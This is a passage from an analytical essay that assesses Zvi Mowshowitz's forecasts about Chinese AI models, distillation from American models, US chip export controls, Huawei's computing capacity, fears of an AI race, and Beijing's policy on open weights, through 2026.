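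Lambert gave his own estimate in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, looked at mathematics problems that a model must answer without writing out steps. Performance on these depends mostly on the first stage of training, where Chinese models seem to be weakest. The UK AI Security Institute's figure is for short hacking tasks, at which open models are relatively good.

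| Model | Estimate by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | Amodei | 7–10 |
| R1, January 2025 | Mowshowitz, looking back | about 8 |
| R1-0528, May 2025 | Wildeford | 4 to 11, depending on the subject |
| V4, April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3–6 |
| Open models before Kimi K3, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Lambert | 3–5 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mowshowitz | at least 4, probably about 6 |
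| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Greenblatt | about 8 |

Mowshowitz's figure for R1 seems inconsistent with his view that it was only slightly worse than o1, which had been on sale for less than two months. He explained that DeepSeek had matched some key features quickly by following OpenAI, but that the company as a whole was further behind. His figure also agrees with Amodei's for V3.

In months, the gap seems to have narrowed since January 2025, or at least not grown. Mowshowitz accepted this but argued that "the months are denser now", because the whole field was moving faster. A year earlier, the institute had put the gap at 6 to 10 months. The midpoint of the estimates fell from 8 months to 5.5, so progress would have to be about 45% faster for the gap in ability to be as wide as before. A speedup of that size is plausible, but Mowshowitz didn't measure it.

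Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A preliminary, unofficial score on that scale put Kimi K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. By that measure, in July 2026 the model was six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX.

### Distillation

The lag between released models can understate how far behind the follower is if it has been learning from the leader's outputs. In the week of the crash, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had violated OpenAI's terms of service by training on its models' outputs. David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House, called the evidence substantial, and Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, said DeepSeek had stolen American technology.

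Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had probably broken OpenAI's terms but had almost certainly not committed theft in the sense OpenAI implied. DeepSeek had explained how it trained both V3 and R1, and he considered V3, the more impressive achievement, "definitely not distillation at all". When the investor Vinod Khosla said R1 made the same mistakes as o1, Mowshowitz answered that similar models trained by similar methods often would. He also thought this kind of copying would happen whatever anyone did about it.

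The technical evidence mostly supports him on R1. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek could have collected o1's answers but not the full reasoning behind them. R1-Zero also learned to reason without worked examples. "Definitely" was too strong for V3, though, because he couldn't inspect its training text, which could easily have included answers people copied from ChatGPT.

By June 2025 Mowshowitz was more suspicious and called DeepSeek's denial questionable. R1-0528's writing was less like that of OpenAI's GPT-4o and more like that of Gemini, which at the time showed users its reasoning. Even Teortaxes, usually DeepSeek's strongest defender, thought the claim of distillation was sound. Mowshowitz concluded that DeepSeek might be matching American models 4 to 8 months old but be a year or more behind in its ability to advance the field on its own.

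Anthropic then published *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying from Claude. Its entry in Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory* lists more than 16 million conversations from more than 24,000 fake accounts. That is strong evidence that Chinese laboratories were copying from Claude systematically, and it makes DeepSeek's earlier denials harder to trust. It isn't evidence that R1 was a copy of o1, which was OpenAI's model. The numbers also support Mowshowitz's argument that copying is hard to stop, because they average about 670 conversations per account, and an account with that many might not look very different from a busy customer's.

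Mowshowitz thought it was clear that distillation from Claude was part of how Moonshot made Kimi K3, but "nothing close to the whole story". In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Florian Brand, an engineer at the American company Prime Intellect, said the worry about distillation was largely overblown, since it takes up only a small part of training and American companies do it too. Thinking Machines, an American lab, had just used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its own model, Inkling.

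### American companies that use Chinese models

Chinese models found American customers without catching up to American models. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. Adoption therefore extends beyond hobbyists, though two examples are too few to show how common it is.

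This is compatible with what Mowshowitz said about capability. Outside advanced mathematics, he had recommended V3.2 only to people who didn't need the best model, could put up with a slow one, cared about price or openness, and weren't worried about security. He presented these conditions as narrow, but they may be ordinary for a company that sorts millions of customer messages. Ball saw V4's usefulness to businesses more clearly, calling it useful raw material for new companies worldwide and wishing that the United States had an equivalent. Mowshowitz suggested Google's Gemma 4 as a candidate but left open whether it was good enough.

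Open weights also make how widely a model can be used depend less on its maker's supply of chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot published the weights later that month, after which an American company could run K3 on American chips.

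## What Washington and Beijing would do

### R1 and the case for export controls

After R1, critics argued that the American export controls on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, had failed, because a Chinese company had nearly matched OpenAI. Mowshowitz didn't think R1 was evidence of that. DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips, so R1 showed how much a good team could do with American hardware. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had already said that access to chips was the company's main constraint. The controls had also barely begun to have an effect. Data centres keep their chips for years, so a ban on new ones does the most harm once foreign rivals have moved on to a better generation. Mowshowitz quoted the policy researcher Samuel Hammond in support, who expected the controls to widen the gap between American and Chinese AI in 2025 and 2026.

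Without Hammond's dates, the argument would be hard to refute, because a supporter could treat a weak Chinese model as proof that the controls work and a strong one as proof that they need more time. By the summer of 2026, the gap between American and Chinese models, measured in months, hadn't grown and had perhaps narrowed, so his forecast has little support so far.

Opponents of the controls also argued that scarcity had made DeepSeek efficient. Suppose a laboratory's useful compute is its number of chips multiplied by what it gets out of each one. If controls leave it with a tenth of the chips, its engineers must become ten times as efficient to make up for the loss. For the controls to backfire, the engineers must also find savings that they would have missed with more chips and that American companies can't copy. DeepSeek published its methods, so they were easy to copy. As Mowshowitz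 noted, savings on this scale pay for themselves quickly, so even a company with plenty of chips has a reason to look for them.

A second argument was that the controls help Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, by removing its strongest competitor and pushing Chinese programmers to write software for its Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Mowshowitz answered that China was already developing its own chips as fast as it could and wouldn't slow down if America sold it more.

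The Trump administration later relied on the related idea that sales would keep China dependent. Howard Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025). The think tank ITIF made a fuller case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), arguing that sales take revenue from Chinese chip companies, pay for research on the next American chips, and keep the leading Chinese AI companies on American technology.

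Mowshowitz called the national "tech stack", in which a country's models depend on its own chips, a mirage. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and he thought engineers could move most models between chips with only a modest loss of efficiency. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips in 2025 suggests that switching can be harder. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* objects more persuasively that Beijing is trying to end its dependence on American technology, so it has strong reason to stop its companies from coming to rely on it.

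### Huawei's chips and China's total compute

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its power capacity by counting the cooling units in satellite photographs, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out what was inside. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100:

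105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The older chips bring the total to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the Horinger site by early 2028.

China is short of AI chips rather than buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, so China has about 43% as much. The gap in AI chips is far wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic, and claims that even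 if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. That implies Nvidia's future output will be more than 200 times Huawei's present output, a gap that is larger partly because the dates differ.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

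Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to US export controls, but those controls cover several things. The limits on memory and chip-making equipment restrict what Huawei can produce, and would do so even if Nvidia could sell freely in China. Huawei's low output is therefore good evidence that those limits work, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether America should also ban sales of finished chips.

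Huawei's chip shortage weakens two of the arguments for selling American chips to China. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. Since Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, it would lose few of them to Nvidia, and American sales would do little to slow it down. Gaining customers wouldn't help it grow much faster either. Competition could still force Huawei to lower its prices, which would leave it less money for research.

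The best evidence that the controls help Huawei comes from software. DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash, one of its current models, on Huawei's Ascend chips, and says those chips already handle a large amount of its users' traffic (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't buy elsewhere and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes them useful. Shan and Patel think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. If other Chinese companies use the code, Nvidia would find it harder to win them back, even if Washington lifted every restriction. Mowshowitz was probably right that China wouldn't have built fewer chips without the controls, but he gave too little weight to their effect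 on which chips programmers write software for.

Running a finished model is easier than training one, though. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, large-scale training on Chinese chips is already possible, but that doesn't show that a company can train one of the world's best models on them.

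China is less far behind in models than these chip figures would lead us to expect, partly because its companies haven't been limited to chips in China. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information and The New York Times, says Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres abroad and needed them to train Kimi K3. Smuggling and distillation also helped Chinese companies.

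### What Washington did with the controls

On 27 January 2025 Mowshowitz wasn't very worried that Washington would drop the controls. He thought the officials in charge knew how foolish that would be, and that Trump was "not going to be down for" selling China chips because its engineers had impressed him. Prominent investors then called for more sales, among them Chamath Palihapitiya, who disclosed a conflict of interest. On 29 January Mowshowitz listed ending the controls as one of two deadly mistakes that America seemed dangerously close to making. He didn't explain why his view had changed, but the second view was the better forecast.

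Also on 29 January, reports appeared that the administration might restrict the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. Mowshowitz took this as a strong sign that the diffusion rule, Biden's country-by-country limits on chip exports, would survive. The administration blocked the H20 in April, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock, as Fortune (2025) reported. But on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced it was withdrawing it. Mowshowitz had treated the two policies as a single measure of how strict Trump would be, but unlike the H20 ban, which was aimed at China, the diffusion rule also limited sales to friendly countries whose business Trump wanted.

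The H20 ban lasted about three months. In July the administration told Nvidia it could resume sales, largely because the company had pleaded to do so, according to Semafor's *Nvidia resumes sale of AI chips to China* (2025). In August the administration demanded a share of the revenue, 15% according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a sharp break in American strategy, though it thought the next decisions would matter more. The Commerce Department now approves licences case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. CFR calculated that three million of them would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw computing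 power as an H100, so three million would equal roughly 37 data centres the size of Horinger.

Mowshowitz had opposed selling even the H20, which he saw as Nvidia's attempt to get around the spirit of the rules. *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, his response to the H200 decision, argued that America was about to sell much of its greatest advantage "for 30 pieces of silver". Nvidia was already selling every chip it could make, so each chip sent to China was one an American company couldn't have. He saw almost no good argument for the sales and blamed David Sacks, among others, for putting Nvidia's interests first. He did not mention in the post that he had once thought Trump would never agree to this.

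Mowshowitz's original sentence is defensible if read literally, because Trump didn't say China had impressed him. Trump's reasons were American jobs, tax revenue and his dislike of the weaker chips Nvidia had designed to satisfy Biden's limits. But Mowshowitz had meant to reassure readers that the controls were safe, and Trump loosened those on the H20 and H200.

He did say that the decision would do little harm if China refused the chips. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, describes how Chinese commentators argued over whether to accept them, weighing faster progress against independence from America. By late 2026 Beijing was blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, according to Parekh. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would stop selling to China. This is also the clearest evidence against Lutnick's plan, because Beijing never let China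 become addicted to American chips.

Washington tightened its rules in the same week. Since 19 November, data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil have needed an American licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing sites have 90 days to get one. Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the American lead, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if distillation also became impossible. Because chips abroad are now harder to rent as well, 2027 should be a better test of Hammond's argument than the two years he named.

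Mowshowitz's forecast about tariffs did better. In January 2025 Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's. Mowshowitz thought the idea was insane, because America was restricting exports to keep chips at home while proposing to tax imports of the same chips. He expected that Trump was mostly bluffing, wanted new TSMC factories in America, and would settle for a minor win. In March TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona. Trump did impose a 25% tariff in January 2026, but it covered only a few advanced chips and exempted those for American data centres. It also let the government collect its share of H200 sales, because those chips pass through the United States on their way to China. Trump left open the possibility of a broader tariff.

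### The fear of a race

Mowshowitz worried more about the other deadly mistake. He thought Americans might panic as they had in the late 1950s over the "missile gap", the false belief that the Soviet Union had far more missiles. The country would then rush to build AI more capable than humans and abandon any safety work that took time or money. He admitted that racing might be the least bad option if DeepSeek were about to build such a system and publish its weights, but he didn't think DeepSeek was about to do that.

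Mowshowitz saw the danger even in people he agreed with about chips. He supported the call in Amodei's January essay for tighter export controls, including a ban on the H20. But Amodei wanted them partly so that America and its allies could pull ahead. Amodei argued that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only democracies would have the most powerful AI for a while, and that this lead might become permanent because such systems can help build better ones. Mowshowitz found this "alarming and deeply disappointing" from a company founded to make AI safe. Nathan Labenz, a podcaster he quotes, counted 24 uses of the word "control" in the essay, all about exports, and no mention of safety or alignment.

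The word count is weak evidence, because the essay was about trade policy and Amodei had written about safety elsewhere. Mowshowitz's objection to the reasoning is stronger. Amodei wrote as if each country were a single actor, but several American companies might race each other just as hard as they raced China. A lead over China makes AI safer only if the leading companies use it to slow down.

R1 did add to the pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by promising to bring forward some releases, which Mowshowitz took to mean moving faster with fewer precautions. Sacks cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had revoked it the day R1 came out, so the panic can't have caused the decision.

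The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and called for cutting regulation. It also recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, and testing the most capable models for national security risks. Mowshowitz disliked the rhetoric but called the plan itself "pretty good". In September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments are a small burden compared with delaying a model, and the companies can withdraw from them.

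Amodei provided the best evidence against the fear when he announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If the American lead is three to six months, six weeks is a quarter to a half of it. Mowshowitz had found this kind of use of a lead missing from the earlier essay. The practical effect may be small, since the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

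Companies haven't dropped every burdensome precaution, so the strong version of Mowshowitz's fear hasn't come true. But rivalry with China does shape nearly every argument about AI, as he also feared, and he contributed to that himself. In arguing against selling the H200, he described compute as the most important weapon in the AI race and accused supporters of the sale of not prioritising "beating China". He was partly using his opponents' own terms against them, but a reader who accepted those terms would also find it harder to accept a pause.

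### Beijing and open weights

DeepSeek's stated aim was to build AGI and publish it. Mowshowitz didn't think the Communist Party would allow that for long, because it wants to stay in control and nobody can control a model once its weights are public. For example, DeepSeek's website censored R1's answers on subjects the party dislikes, but people who ran the model on their own machines got balanced ones. Mowshowitz thought the government hadn't understood what V3 and R1 were until after their release. When Joshua Achiam of OpenAI suggested that in ten years the party would have to choose between its AI industry and ideological control, Mowshowitz replied that it would be lucky to have two years, and guessed that it had less.

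He also doubted that DeepSeek would keep its models open. Liang had said the company wouldn't close them, because it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first. Mowshowitz thought the word "first" made this promise a "maybe", since OpenAI had also begun by publishing its work. He asked R1 to check the translation, and its answer leaned towards reading the statement as a lasting commitment.

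Nearly two years later, the party hasn't forced the choice. Xi Jinping invited Liang to a meeting with leading business figures in February 2025, and that August the government's "AI Plus" plan called for supporting open-source AI. DeepSeek published V4 in April 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. In September, Everlyn and colleagues were still describing a run of strong open releases from China, including a new model from Z.ai.

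Beijing has been able to put off the decision because its rules on generative AI apply mainly to services for the public in China. Companies can filter their own apps and still publish the weights, and most of the people who run them unfiltered are abroad. Open models also win foreign users for companies that don't have enough chips to serve them. Mowshowitz could fairly answer that his argument was about AGI, and that no Chinese company has published anything the party would see as a threat to its rule. But his deadline depended on AI reaching that point very quickly.

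The Chinese government has also taken more control of the companies in other ways. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, predicted in January 2025 that official attention would be a "double-edged sword" for DeepSeek, bringing resources and scrutiny. Within two months, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. Officials then pushed the company towards Huawei's chips, which helped delay its next model. Mowshowitz had asked how the party would counter a company that wanted to give AGI away. So far the party has restricted DeepSeek's chip purchases and staff travel but has let the company keep publishing its models.
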